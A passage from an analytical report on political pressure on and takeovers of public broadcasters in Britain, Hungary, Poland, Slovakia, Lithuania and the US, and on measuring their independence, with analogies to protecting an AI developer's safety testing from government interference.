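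It is unclear how much of this was government pressure. Barnett (2025), in *The political meddling that led to BBC crisis*, blames the board members whom ministers had appointed, saying they led the dissent that left the BBC unable to defend itself or admit its error. Michael Prescott, who wrote the memo, and another former adviser told MPs that no one member had dominated the standards committee. Both accounts could be true, since the committee was much smaller than the board. There is no public evidence that a minister demanded the November resignations.

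The open pressure came from Donald Trump, a foreign president who has no say over the BBC's charter or income. Shah sent a personal letter of apology to the White House, but the BBC refused to pay compensation, as von Lehe (2026) reports in *BBC Fights Back After ‘Surprise’ Decision in $5B Trump Lawsuit*. Trump sued in Florida in December 2025 for at least $10 billion, and von Lehe says the claim has since fallen to about $5 billion. At $1.30 to the pound, $5 billion is roughly the BBC's annual income from the licence fee.

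On 10 November 2026 Judge Jeffrey Kuntz, whom Trump had nominated that April, let the defamation claim go ahead and dismissed a second claim about unfair business practices (Associated Press, *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed*, 2026). At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Kuntz did not decide whether the BBC had defamed Trump. The BBC argued that it had shown the programme only in Britain and that a Florida court had no jurisdiction. On 1 December an appeals court refused to intervene. The three judges were appointed by Trump, Joe Biden and Barack Obama (Erik Larson, Bloomberg, *BBC Loses Long-Shot Appeal to Throw Out Trump Defamation Lawsuit*, 2026).

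The trial is due to start on 3 May 2027. Trump must first answer questions from the BBC's lawyers for seven hours, by 22 January, according to Tom Sanders (2026), in *Trump granted delay in $10 billion BBC lawsuit deposition*. The BBC has so far held out longer than some richer companies. The American network ABC (unrelated to Australia's ABC) agreed to pay $15 million to settle a Trump lawsuit in December 2024. Paramount, the owner of CBS, agreed to pay $16 million in July 2025 while it waited for federal approval of a merger. The BBC needs no such approval, but it is paying its lawyers while it cuts its budget and negotiates its future with the British government.

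An AI developer would make mistakes far more often than a broadcaster, because its models would answer millions of questions a day that no editor checks. A minister who wanted its head of safety gone would soon have a genuine error to complain about. The BBC's two crises suggest that the best protection is to find and publish an error before an opponent does. The BBC had about ten months to do that with the *Panorama* edit.

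### Pressure that left little record

Most of these cases are known because somebody refused and a row followed. The BBC's own list of its disputes with government, in BBC's *Editorial independence*, consists by its own description of rows "that made headline news". Crawley wrote in 1980 that the spectacular clashes came into public view only occasionally. Quiet requests have taken much longer to surface:

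| Pressure | Form | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| MI5 vetting of BBC staff, from the 1930s | Private arrangement | 1985, from a newspaper |
| Eden's alleged takeover order, 1956 | Private threat | 1968, from a memoir |
| Officials' viewing of *The War Game*, 1965 | Private consultation | In outline at the time, in detail decades later |
| Brittan's letter, 1985 | Letter to the chair | Within days |
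| Ban on voices, 1988 | Published order | The same day |
| Search of Australia's ABC, 2019 | Warrant | While it was happening |

*The War Game* was a BBC film about a nuclear attack on Britain. The BBC's chair, a former head of the civil service, thought it might turn viewers against nuclear weapons and invited senior officials to a private screening. The BBC then announced that the film was too horrifying to broadcast and that it had made the decision itself. Historians still disagree about how far the government influenced it. The BBC finally showed the film on 31 July 1985, the day after its governors cancelled *Real Lives*.

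Governments can sometimes influence a broadcaster without asking for anything. Harding, who ran BBC News, says that the director-general and the chair are always thinking about the next charter and funding settlement, and that the BBC has to "second-guess" the consequences of its mistakes because it answers to politicians. An editor who drops a story for that reason may leave no written record, and may honestly describe the choice as news judgement.

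Asking officials to intervene privately can seem ordinary, as Prescott's evidence to MPs shows. He had sent his memo to the BBC's board and then to the culture department and Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator. He accepted that both had, and should have, very limited powers over the BBC, but hoped that someone senior would have a "quiet word" with its leaders. If that had worked, the BBC might have corrected a real error sooner, and the public might never have known that an official had prompted it.

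The effect on the record could be large. Suppose officials privately press broadcasters 100 times, and the broadcasters give in 60 times and refuse 40 times. Half the refusals become public, because people are proud of them and put them in their memoirs, but only one surrender in 20 does. Historians would then know of 20 refusals and three surrenders, and would conclude that broadcasters resist 87 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 40 per cent.

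These numbers are invented, and some unrecorded cases would make broadcasters look more independent, such as when an official rings an editor, is politely refused and drops the matter. But broadcasters have good reason to publicise their resistance and not their compliance, so the known cases probably overstate how often they resist.

The choice of countries adds to the bias, because all the cases here come from Britain and Australia, which have competitive elections, a private press and courts that ministers generally obey. Few captured or controlled outlets have records of successfully refusing government demands, and Demos cites a 2025 survey that put 512 of the world's 606 state and public media outlets in that group.

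An AI developer could reduce the problem by logging every contact with a minister's office and publishing the log after a few months. The log would have included Brittan's letter and Prescott's private conversation, but it would not show that a head of safety had shortened the tests from three months to two because next year's budget was still undecided.

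## Broadcasters taken over by governments

The BBC and Australia's ABC made concessions under pressure but kept their legal form and most of their managers. Governments in Hungary, Poland, Slovakia and the United States went further, replacing the people who ran public broadcasters or closing the broadcasters down, usually within a year of taking office. Most of these governments changed the law first, so they could act largely within it.

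### Hungary's nine-year terms

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won Hungary's election in April 2010. Fidesz and a small ally took about 53 per cent of the party-list vote and 68 per cent of the seats. A two-thirds majority in parliament can amend the constitution and fill posts that the law reserves for candidates with wide support.

Hungary's parliament passed the new government's first media law in July, less than two months after the government took office. The law had parliament elect the five members of a regulator, the Media Council, to nine-year terms by a two-thirds majority. Such a rule can be strong protection when parties have to bargain over the names, as they do in Germany, which elects its constitutional judges by two-thirds for 12 years. Fidesz held two-thirds of the seats in parliament, so it didn't need to bargain, and in October its own candidates took all five places on the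 council.

From January 2011 a Hungarian state fund called MTVA took over the staff, studios and archives of public television, public radio and the news agency MTI. The chair of the Media Council chose the fund's head. The stations kept their names, directors and supervisory boards, but they employed hardly anyone and ordered their programmes from MTVA, so a station director's legal protections no longer covered the newsroom. An AI developer with a well-protected board could lose its independence in the same way if a separate state company owned its computers and employed its engineers.

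MTVA dismissed about 1,000 people in 2011. That December its editors blurred the face of a former president of the Supreme Court in a news report. Two of its journalists went on hunger strike in protest, and MTVA dismissed them before the end of the month. In 2020 Radio Free Europe published a recording of a senior editor telling colleagues before the 2019 European election that the institution did not support the opposition. In the 2022 campaign public television gave Orbán's challenger five minutes to speak, the minimum the law required.

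The first Media Council's terms lasted until October 2019, past two general elections. Fidesz then elected four new members, whose terms would end in late 2028. The chair's term was due to end in September 2022, a few months after the April 2022 election, but she resigned a year early, and parliament elected a successor for nine years, until the end of 2030. If another party had won in 2022, it would have faced more than six years with a council chosen by Fidesz. Long terms protect independence when different governments fill the seats, but when one party fills them all, they preserve its influence after it loses an election.

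Fidesz kept winning elections until Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, beat it in April 2026, so no government with an ordinary majority ever had to work with that council. Magyar presented a media bill on 12 June, according to Pester Lloyd's *„Echte öffentliche Medien statt Parteipropaganda“* (2026). Parliament passed it on 23 June by 145 votes to 39, according to Teraz.sk's *V Maďarsku sa skončilo doterajšie vedenie verejnoprávnych médií* (2026). The heads of the public media lost their posts on 27 June, 15 days after the bill appeared. If Tisza had won only 120 of the 199 seats, it could still have formed a government, but it would have been 13 votes short of the two-thirds it needed to change the rules on media supervision, assuming every member voted.

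Hungarian state television suspended its news and publicly apologised for its lies, while Fidesz supporters protested, according to Oberbucher (2026) in *Wie Orbáns Medien jetzt umgebaut werden*. A new law abolished MTVA, merging it with the broadcaster Duna Média into a company called MRTV. It also made MTI autonomous again and created an Independent Public Media Board. Komarova (2026) reports in *Hungary* that a delegation of press freedom groups welcomed these changes in November, but noted that MRTV and MTI still had no permanent chief executives and that the government was proposing a large budget cut.

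Hungarian critics thought the repair resembled the original takeover in some ways. Portfolio.hu's *Heteken belül megváltozhat Magyarország közmédiája* (2026) notes that the bill went through quickly as an individual member's motion, and argues that it left old loopholes open. Fidesz had introduced its 2010 media laws the same way, which avoids the public consultation that a government bill requires. Serdült (2026), in *Papíron jól néz ki az új közmédia*, praised the draft's balanced boards and open competitions for senior posts, but warned that a few political appointees could override them.

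### Poland's two takeovers

In Poland, the governing party needed only an ordinary parliamentary majority to take control of the public broadcasters. Law and Justice (PiS) won 235 of the 460 seats in the lower house in October 2015. Its members introduced a media bill on 28 December, and both houses had passed it by 31 December. President Andrzej Duda, who came from the same party, signed it on 7 January 2016. The next day, the law ended the terms of everyone on the boards of TVP, the public television company, and Polish Radio. That same day, 11 days after the bill was introduced, the treasury minister put Jacek Kurski, a former PiS politician, in charge of TVP.

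Several heads of TVP channels resigned in protest. Polish Radio's main station alternated the national and European anthems on the hour to draw attention to the bill. More than 200 journalists later lost or left their jobs in public media.

In the summer of 2016 a second law gave a new National Media Council, on which PiS had a majority, the power to appoint managers. That December the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament had wrongly excluded an older body, the National Broadcasting Council, from these appointments. The government did not change the law to comply.

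Election observers from the OSCE, a European security organisation, concluded in 2020 that TVP's coverage had served as a campaign tool for Duda, who narrowly won a second term. They criticised TVP again over the 2023 election, reporting that it favoured the governing party and was hostile to the opposition. PiS still lost its majority at that election, so control of TVP was not enough to keep it in office.

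Donald Tusk's new government took office on 13 December 2023 and had no easy legal way to replace TVP's managers. The National Media Council could replace them, but its members' terms ran until 2028, and Duda could veto any new law. The culture minister, Bartłomiej Sienkiewicz, therefore used the state's powers as the sole shareholder of TVP, Polish Radio and the news agency PAP. On 19 December he dismissed their heads under ordinary company law and appointed new supervisory boards, which chose new managers. The next day the news channel TVP Info and two other channels began carrying other stations' signals instead of their own. PiS politicians occupied TVP buildings. Duda vetoed money for public media on 23 December, and four days later Sienkiewicz put the companies into liquidation, which gave him a further legal basis for running them through liquidators.

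The obvious objection is that the minister ignored a statute giving these appointments to the National Media Council. Poland's Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, which had criticised the PiS takeover, also doubted that this one was legal. A court official at first refused to register TVP's new directors, but a court later registered the liquidation.

On 17 November 2026 Warsaw prosecutors decided that Sienkiewicz had not exceeded his powers, according to WirtualneMedia.pl's *Zmiany władz TVP, Polskiego Radia i PAP. Prokuratura umorzyła część śledztwa* (2026). They reasoned that parliament had left a gap in the law by not acting on the Tribunal's 2016 ruling, and that the minister could fill it with company law. The decision is not final, and the prosecutors are still investigating whether interrupting the channels caused TVP financial damage. Since 2016 whoever is Poland's justice minister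 has also headed the prosecution service, so a decision in favour of a former minister of the same government will probably not persuade PiS.

### Slovakia's new broadcaster

Robert Fico's government took office in Slovakia in October 2023 and began by cutting the funding of RTVS, the public broadcaster. The previous government had replaced the licence fee with a guaranteed 0.17 per cent of national income. Fico's majority lowered the share to 0.12 per cent, a reduction of almost 30 per cent.

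The culture minister, Martina Šimkovičová, then proposed to abolish RTVS. Thousands of people marched against the plan in Bratislava, and presenters wore black on air. Parliament passed the law on 20 June 2024 with the votes of 78 of its 150 members. On 1 July a new body, STVR, replaced RTVS and took over its buildings, staff and channels. The government named four members of STVR's council and parliament elected five.

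RTVS's director, Ľuboš Machaj, had about three years of his term left. His post disappeared along with the broadcaster, so nobody had to dismiss him or show that he had done anything wrong. A fixed term or a for-cause removal rule protects an official only while the post exists. A minister could replace an AI developer in the same way with little disruption. The new body would keep the same models, computers and engineers, but it would have no head of safety and no testing rules until somebody chose them.

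*Machaj, Hroncová či Maďarič vyzvali na zmeny v STVR* (Michalko, 2026) reports that Machaj and other former heads of RTVS launched a campaign in June 2026 that harshly criticised STVR. STVR's managers answered that many of the claims were untrue. Its director, Martina Flašíková, attributes a fall in trust in the broadcaster to Slovaks' low trust in the media generally (Teraz.sk's *Flašíková* (2026)). That may explain part of the fall, but the media regulator has also found a clear breach. Novinky's *STVR porušila zákon. Moderátorka během diskuse se Šimkovičovou podporovala ministryni* reports that an STVR presenter failed to balance a discussion and used her own opinions to support the guest, Šimkovičová. STVR received only a formal warning. One programme is weak evidence about a whole broadcaster, but this one matters more because the guest was the minister who had proposed creating STVR.

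### Disputes in Lithuania and the Czech Republic

Lithuania's governing coalition has moved more slowly. In late 2025 it tried to make it easier to dismiss the head of LRT, the national broadcaster, and thousands of people protested in Vilnius. Parliament passed a revised law in 2026, and the president signed it on 12 June (LRT, 2026). Two weeks later, 37 opposition members of parliament took the law to the Constitutional Court.

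Meanwhile, LRT's council began a case against the director general, Monika Garbačiauskaitė-Budrienė, over undisclosed information about people who had sold services to LRT. Prosecutors had found that LRT broke rules on accountability for public money. Her lawyer replied that this did not make her personally responsible, according to Daily Baltic's *LRT council weighs director's dismissal over undisclosed service providers* (2026). The council found that she had breached her duties and confirmed the finding by secret ballot on 19 October (BNS, *LRT taryba pakartotinai patvirtino Monikos Garbačiauskaitės-Budrienės darbo pareigų pažeidimą*, 2026).

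The complaint may be well founded, which makes the case hard to judge from outside. The members of parliament who went to court cited the Venice Commission, a group of constitutional lawyers that advises the Council of Europe. By their account in Daily Baltic's *Lawmakers ask Lithuania’s Constitutional Court to expedite LRT law case* (2026), the commission said new dismissal rules should apply only to directors appointed after the rules took effect. Otherwise the law could look as if it targeted one person. In September the court agreed to treat the case as urgent, according to Lrytas' *Konstituciniame Teisme* (2026).

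The Czech dispute has been mainly about money. Andrej Babiš's coalition, which took office in December 2025, promised to abolish the television and radio licence fees and pay for public broadcasting from the state budget. By November 2026 a record number of people had demonstrated in Prague to keep the fee, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Ustawa medialna czeka na ruch premiera. Donald Tusk zwleka* (2026). In Slovakia, paying from the budget made the first funding cut easier, although it isn't a takeover in itself.

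### Voice of America

Voice of America (VOA), the US government's international broadcaster, operated in 49 languages at the start of 2025. It is part of a federal body, the US Agency for Global Media, whose chief by law needs the approval of a bipartisan advisory board to appoint or remove VOA's director. President Trump dismissed six of the board's seven members in January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Blocks US Officials From Firing Voice of America Director* (2025), leaving only the secretary of state, who is always a member.

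On 14 March Trump signed an order to cut the agency back to what the law required. The agency put 1,042 employees on leave and stopped VOA's broadcasts. Its inspector general later found that the agency had made most of the changes in one day. Congress had no vote on any of this. In April Judge Royce Lamberth ordered the agency to bring the staff back, but an appeals court suspended much of that order in May. By then the workforce was down to "a token presence" (Michigan Public, 2025).

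Kari Lake, the Trump official running the agency, also tried to remove VOA's director, Michael Abramowitz. She first offered him a transfer to a shortwave station in North Carolina. On 28 August 2025 Lamberth ruled that she could not dismiss him without the board's approval. Trump had made the dismissal harder by emptying the board and not nominating new members, because no working board was left to approve it.

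The next day Lake ordered mass layoffs. Lamberth voided them in March 2026 because Lake had been running the agency as acting chief without Senate confirmation (Washington Examiner's *Judge voids Voice of America layoffs*). In another order that month, he told the agency to undo the shutdown. On 10 November 2026, three appeals judges upheld his ruling on Abramowitz, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Trump administration illegally fired Voice of America director, federal appeals court rules* (2026).

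VOA's staff have won most of the important rulings, but the broadcaster has hardly recovered. In October 2026 it was broadcasting in eight languages, none of them English, according to #SaveVOA's *Timeline of the VOA shutdown*, which supporters of the broadcaster maintain. Its main English website had just reopened after nearly 19 months. In September, Lamberth asked the government's lawyers, "Why have you refused to tell me what happened to the agency?" He also asked how much the agency had spent of the $653 million that Congress had voted it for the year. VOA still had funding when the executive stopped its work, whereas the Corporation for Public Broadcasting closed because Congress cancelled its funding.

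An AI developer whose safety staff spent 19 months on leave would release several generations of models without them, and no later court ruling could make up for the missed tests. The Abramowitz ruling is more encouraging, as it came more than four months after the Supreme Court let presidents dismiss the heads of many agencies at will. Abramowitz ranks below an agency head, and the government's lawyers failed to persuade either court that the president must be able to remove him freely. A rule requiring the board's approval to dismiss the head of safety might therefore survive in America even if the board members' own protection from dismissal does not.

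### The order of steps

These takeovers followed a similar order. The government first weakened those who could refuse its demands, by appointing allies to the regulator, removing the board or cutting funding. It then changed the rules or abolished the broadcaster, replaced its leaders and cut the newsroom. The programmes changed only after these steps.

| Takeover | From taking office to the main legal step | From that step to new leaders | First safeguard to fail | Majority needed |
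|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, 2010 | Under 2 months | Under 3 months, for the Media Council | The two-thirds rule | Two-thirds, which Fidesz had |
| Poland, 2015–16 | 1.5 months | 8 days | Fixed terms | Simple, plus the president's signature |
| Slovakia, 2023–24 | 8 months | 11 days, for the old director's removal | The guaranteed share of national income | Simple |
| Lithuania, 2025–26 | Almost 9 months | The director was still in dispute in October 2026 | The director's protection from dismissal | Simple, plus the president's signature |
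| Voice of America, 2025 | Under 2 months | The courts blocked the director's removal | The bipartisan board | None |

A government needed only a simple majority to take control where parliament could change the broadcaster's law through ordinary legislation. Hungary required two-thirds of seats, but an electoral system that rewards the largest party can give it that many seats with half the votes. A rule that required some opposition members to agree would have been harder for Fidesz to satisfy alone.

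Protest seems to have gained time in Lithuania, where the first attempt stalled, but it did not stop the laws in Poland or Slovakia. Speed helped the Polish government, because parliament passed the bill before opponents could organise much. The three extra months of testing that the safety staff wanted before the April release are about eight times as long as PiS needed to take over TVP.

Polish viewers noticed the change in TVP's evening news within weeks, and foreign observers could measure it. It would be much harder to see that an AI developer had shortened its tests.

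### Restoring independence lawfully

A government that inherits a captured broadcaster can follow the existing rules and leave its opponents' appointees in place for years, or bypass the rules, as Sienkiewicz did, and set a precedent for its successors. If PiS wins Poland's next general election, due by late 2027, its culture minister could dismiss TVP's managers under company law and cite the Warsaw prosecutors in defence.

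Tusk's government has not replaced its improvised arrangement with a proper one. Rzeczpospolita, citing the radio station RMF FM, reports that Tusk blocked the culture ministry's media bill in July 2026, supposedly because he feared losing control over what public media said. The ministry has since split the bill into three parts, one of which would abolish the National Media Council. Tusk's circle expects President Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS supported, to veto any useful change. The finance ministry also objects, because funding public media from the budget would cost about 25 billion zloty over ten years.

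TVP depends on government grants, which had reached 1.15 billion zloty for the year by early August 2026, according to WirtualneMedia.pl's *Ćwierć miliarda w wakacje. TVP znów wsparta z budżetu państwa* (2026). In June Katarzyna Pełczyńska-Nałęcz, a governing coalition politician, said that TVP was again becoming a propaganda outlet for certain coalition parties. Her remark was reported in *Ależ w koalicji kipi! Pełczyńska-Nałęcz ostro o TVP w likwidacji* by wPolityce, which opposes the government and so had a reason to publicise it, but a coalition politician had little to gain by inventing the charge.

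Under Ginsburg's insurance theory, Tusk should pass a law giving up this control before an election he might lose. But PiS could repeal that law in 11 days, so he may reasonably think that he would lose influence now and gain no protection later.

Magyar had the votes to change the law first, which made Hungary's repair legally much sounder than Poland's. Hungary still removed sitting officials by statute, as PiS had done in 2016, and a future two-thirds majority could do the same. The Venice Commission's principle that new dismissal rules should apply only to people appointed later would rule out both removals. If every country had followed it strictly and extended it to abolished posts, Machaj would have finished his term in Slovakia and TVP's managers would have kept their jobs in 2016. The members Fidesz chose for Hungary's Media Council would also have stayed until 2028 and 2030.

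An exception for appointments that a court had already found unlawful would soften this. It would have helped in Poland, where the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the appointment system in 2016, while it still included judges chosen by earlier parliaments, but it would have done little in Hungary, because Fidesz had followed its own law when it filled the Media Council.

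## What cross-country measurements show

Hungary, Poland and Slovakia may be unusual, so researchers have to compare many countries to learn whether good rules usually protect a broadcaster. They need to measure both legal and actual independence. Legal independence is the protection set out in law, and anyone can score it by reading the law. Actual independence is how free the broadcaster is in practice, which depends on phone calls and quiet concessions that outsiders rarely see. Researchers therefore estimate it from something they can count, usually how often the person in charge leaves.

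### Counting departures

The method comes from research on central banks. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, scored the central bank laws of up to 72 countries and counted how often each bank changed its governor. Argentina shows why both measures were needed. Its law gave the governor a four-year term and scored above the median for legal independence. But by tradition governors offered to resign whenever the government or the finance minister changed, and from 1950 to 1989 they served about a year on average.

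Across the whole sample, legal scores had almost no correlation with how often governors changed. Stronger laws were associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where frequent changes of governor were associated with high inflation. Cukierman and colleagues suggested that independence declines seriously once a bank changes its governor more than once every four or five years, because the governor then tends to serve a shorter time than the government.

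Cukierman and Webb (1995), in *Political Influence on the Central Bank*, added a measure of timing, which is the share of changes of government that a change of governor follows within six months. The political scientist Chris Hanretty (2009), in *The Political Independence of Public Service Broadcasters*, combined the two measures into one score for broadcasters:

I = 1 − (TOR + VUL) / 2

TOR, the turnover rate, is one divided by the average number of years a chief executive serves. VUL, for vulnerability, is the share of changes of government followed by a new chief executive within six months. Suppose a broadcaster has had four chief executives in 20 years, an average of five years each, so TOR is 0.2. The government changed five times in that period, and a new chief executive followed within six months once, so VUL is also 0.2 and the score is 0.8. With ten chief executives instead, and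 a new one within six months of four of the five changes of government, TOR would be 0.5, VUL 0.8 and the score 0.35.

### Hanretty's 36 broadcasters

Hanretty calculated this score for 36 cases, all in democracies, using the careers of 266 chief executives. Italian and French television each appear twice because their laws changed. Switzerland's broadcaster scored highest, at 0.96. Germany's ZDF and Australia's ABC scored 0.91, the BBC 0.89 and Poland's TVP 0.75. Slovak television scored 0.39 and Hungarian television 0.36, and both scores date from some years before the takeovers in those countries. None of Hungarian television's directors-general had served a full term.

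Hanretty scored the law using an index of 13 items, each worth between 0 and 1. Half the index covers appointments, including who makes them, how long terms last and whether anyone can dismiss the office-holder. For example, a term of more than six years scores 1 and a four-year term scores 0.4. The other half covers ways to punish or reward a broadcaster, such as control of its income, a ministerial veto over borrowing and repeated questioning in parliament. A licence fee that rises automatically scores 1, while a yearly grant scores 0.

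Hanretty also tested three explanations unrelated to broadcasting law. Politicians might interfere more where parties are far apart politically, or where politicians are used to interfering in the civil service. The third explanation was the size of the market for news, which Hanretty measured by newspaper circulation per 1,000 people in 1975. Where many people bought newspapers, journalists tended to organise earlier and develop common professional rules. Politicians then had less reason to replace one journalist with another, because both would report a story in much the same way.

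A similar mechanism might protect an AI developer. If testers at every company followed the same published methods, a minister would gain less by replacing the people who ran the tests. Written rules also give an organisation something to cite under political pressure, as the BBC had over Suez. Irish politicians accused RTÉ, the national broadcaster, of breaking an agreement by inviting the head of a farmers' association on air. RTÉ showed them that the agreement covered only politicians.

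Polarised parties and a partisan civil service had no significant effect in Hanretty's regression. Legal protection and the news market together, with an adjustment for inflated newspaper sales under communism, explained just over half the variation in the scores:

| Explanation | Estimated effect on the independence score | Probability of so large an estimate by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Legal protection, from 0 to 1 | +0.41 | 2% |
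| Newspaper circulation, if it doubles | +0.09 | 0.7% |

The weakest law in the sample scored 0.15 and the strongest 0.82. Moving from one to the other would raise actual independence by about 0.28, the difference between Romania's broadcaster and Norway's. A country would need about nine times the newspaper circulation to get the same rise. Even so, *Public service broadcasting’s continued rude health*, a later British Academy report by Hanretty, attributes about twice as much of the variation to the news market as to the law.

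These estimates are less certain than they look. When Hanretty included all the explanations at once, the effect of the law fell to 0.32 and was no longer statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Dropping the explanations that had failed was reasonable, because 36 cases are too few to support many variables. The result is also overstated in the thesis. With an effect of 0.41, going from no legal protection to full protection would take a broadcaster less than half the way from negligible to almost total independence, not all the way as claimed.

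Hanretty published a shorter version, *Explaining the De Facto Independence of Public Broadcasters* (2009), in the *British Journal of Political Science*. It also tests whether politicians leave a broadcaster alone when it dominates the market, since interfering would then look like a power grab. The broadcaster's audience share made no significant difference.

In the thesis, Hanretty also forecast the effect of a 2006 reform in Spain, which gave the broadcaster RTVE a board elected by parliament for six years. He expected RTVE's independence to rise from 0.49 to 0.78. According to the regression, the better law accounted for only about 0.12 of that rise. The rest rested on the assumption that RTVE, which had been less independent than its old law predicted, would now be as independent as its new law predicted. The new protection lasted about six years, until a new government changed the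 rules by decree in April 2012 so that an absolute majority could choose the board if parties failed to reach two-thirds.

### Good rules or restrained politicians

Rich, stable democracies tend to have both good broadcasting laws and politicians who refrain from interfering, so a correlation between law and independence may overstate the law's effect. Suppose ten countries have restrained politicians and ten have meddling ones. The broadcaster's head leaves after 10 per cent of changes of government in the first group and 60 per cent in the second, regardless of the law. Eight of the restrained countries have strong laws, but only two of the meddling ones do. Heads of broadcasters would then leave after an average of 20 per cent of changes of government in countries with strong laws and 50 per cent in those with weak laws. A researcher who looked only at the laws would conclude that strong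 ones reduce departures by 30 percentage points, although in this example they have no effect.

Hanretty's control for the news market removes some of this problem, since newspaper circulation was higher in richer and older democracies. But circulation is a rough measure of how politicians behave. Hanretty acknowledged in the thesis that where party discipline is strong, a government that wants to interfere can rewrite the law, but replied that most legal changes up to 2009 had reduced politicians' discretion. That was a fair answer then, but legal changes in Hungary, Poland and Slovakia have since weakened it considerably.

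It is also hard to tell which rules matter. Countries that scored well on appointments nearly always scored well on punishments and rewards too (the two halves of the index have a correlation of 0.91). Few countries have changed one rule while keeping the others, so a regression cannot separate the effect of longer terms from that of more secure funding. Averaging the items may also hide a single fatal weakness, as in a body whose directors have long terms but whose funding can all be cancelled.

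In the six countries that Hanretty's thesis examines in detail, requiring more parties to agree on appointments produced more partisan boards. A minister choosing alone may settle for neutral people, while parties that share the choice find it quicker for each to name a loyalist. Such a board offers some protection, because no faction is likely to have a majority. But an AI developer's board would probably struggle to agree on a three-month delay if each member answered to a party.

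In comparisons of other public bodies, the law also plays a limited role in independence. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) concludes that legal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a regulator to be independent in practice.

### Departures that the score misreads

A chief executive may last because nobody dares to interfere, or because the chief executive already does what the government wants. An AI developer's chief executive who agreed to every April release could serve for 15 years and earn an excellent score for independence. Hanretty points out that only 12 of the 266 chief executives served for more than 12 years, but a compliant one could also leave after six. Cukierman and colleagues suspected that central bank governors in Britain, Denmark, Norway and Iceland had lasted so long partly because they were fairly subservient.

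The recent case histories show how often the timing rule goes wrong:

| Event | Time since the government changed | Counts as a political departure? |
|---|---|---|
| The BBC's governors force out Alasdair Milne, 1987 | Over three years since the last election | No |
| Law and Justice puts its own man in charge of Poland's TVP, 2016 | Under two months | Yes |
| Donald Tusk's government replaces TVP's managers, 2023 | Six days | Yes |
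| Slovakia abolishes the post of Ľuboš Machaj, 2024 | Eight months | No |
| Congress cancels the Corporation for Public Broadcasting's money, 2025 | Six months | No, because its president stayed |

The starkest case is the US Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which Patricia Harrison had run for 20 years when it lost its funding. By this measure, it was becoming more independent until it closed. In Poland, a takeover and an attempt to reverse it count as the same event. The other two forced departures of BBC leaders, Greg Dyke's in 2004 and Tim Davie's in 2025, also came too long after a change of government to count.

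Hanretty's case histories did not always match the scores. The score for Italy's Rai fell from 0.81 to 0.42 after a 1993 reform, even though the reform had reduced the parties' control over hiring. Before the reform, Rai's directors-general had sometimes kept their jobs because the parties were deadlocked or could get what they wanted through the board. Danish broadcasting scored as well as the BBC but seemed less independent on closer inspection. The British Academy report warns against making much of differences between scores above 0.85, and against using the scores to compare a broadcaster with its own past.

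The thesis also concluded that control over funding had mattered little in the countries it examined. The BBC's settlements of 2010 and 2015 and the end of the American corporation, all of which came later, do not fit that conclusion. A measure based on who leaves would not have detected them even if they had come earlier.

A better method is to find out why each person left. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (2026), an International Monetary Fund study, does this for central banks by examining the politics behind 132 changes of governor in 28 economies since 2000. This method takes far more work than counting departures, and researchers still have to judge motives from the outside.

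### Two monitors

Two projects ask experts about broadcasters instead of counting departures. The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom's *Media Pluralism Monitor* covers the European Union and some of its neighbours. Researchers in each country answer a long questionnaire about law and practice, and the centre turns the answers into a risk between 0 and 100 per cent. Public service media come under political independence, an area that also includes state advertising and political information during elections, as the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom (2025) sets out. A score for the whole area is therefore only a rough guide to broadcasters. Hanretty's older scores are alongside for comparison:

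| Country | Risk to political independence, 2026 | Hanretty's score, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 17% | 0.91 |
| Denmark | 24% | 0.89 |
| Lithuania | 29% | 0.53 |
| Latvia | 34% | 0.75 |
| Czech Republic | 35% | 0.64 |
| France | 39% | 0.72 |
| Romania | 58% | 0.65 |
| Serbia | 81% | Not in the sample |

Germany and Denmark do well on both measures, and the results differ most for Lithuania. Its broadcaster had one of the lowest scores in 2009, but the country is now rated low-risk. Lithuania may have improved, or the rest of its media may be freer than its broadcaster. The 2026 edition mainly covers 2025, before Lithuania's parliament passed the new law on its broadcaster. An annual score like this is therefore less useful for warning of a takeover than for recording one.

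The State Media Monitor covers far more of the world. It relies on experts in 170 countries and classifies outlets by funding, by ownership and governance, and by editorial independence, according to the Media and Journalism Research Center's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). An outlet counts as fully independent only if the government controls none of the three. State Media Monitor (2025) put 19 of 606 outlets, or 3 per cent, in that group, most of them in Europe.

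Another 75 outlets fell between those 19 and the 512 that were captured or controlled. They made their own editorial decisions, although the government controlled their funding, management or both. So 94 outlets, nearly 16 per cent, had editorial independence of some kind, and four out of five had it without full structural protection. This supports the view that rules are not strictly necessary, at least while politicians choose not to interfere. But the figures cover a single year, and an outlet that depends on a government's restraint can lose its independence when the government changes.

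The share of outlets without editorial independence has risen from nearly 80 per cent in an early edition to 84 per cent in 2024 and 85 per cent in 2025. Nemeth discussed the early edition with two of the researchers in *For a Democracy, It Is Vital to Be Able to Tell Facts Apart* (2022). Some of the rise comes from wider coverage. The early edition covered 546 outlets in 151 countries, and the 2024 edition alone added 13 countries, according to the Media and Journalism Research Center's *Government-controlled media dominates around the world, says new report* (2024).

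The State Media Monitor's assessments of recent takeovers largely match the case histories. Its *State and Public Media in Europe in 2025* (2025) describes Slovakia as an example of how quickly politicians can destabilise public media. The monitor also upgraded Poland's TVP and Polish Radio after the change of government. The upgrade reflects better programmes and plans for reform, and does not settle whether the minister acted lawfully.

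### What BBC viewers think

A broadcaster's audience can also judge its independence, though viewers see only what it broadcasts. In 2025 the BBC asked people what they thought of it and received 872,701 responses. Ninety-one per cent said it was important for the BBC to be independent of the government of the day, but only 43 per cent thought it was effective at this, and 38 per cent thought it was ineffective (Cooper-Fiske, 2025, *Is BBC effective at being independent?*).

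The BBC invited people who had set up a BBC online account, and heard from those who cared enough to reply. A random sample of the same size would have had a margin of error of about a tenth of a percentage point. *BBC survey shows areas for improvement* (informitv, 2025) reports that 65 per cent of the responses came from people aged 55 or over and less than 8 per cent from people under 35. It also points out that the BBC could have surveyed licence payers, whose names and addresses it holds.

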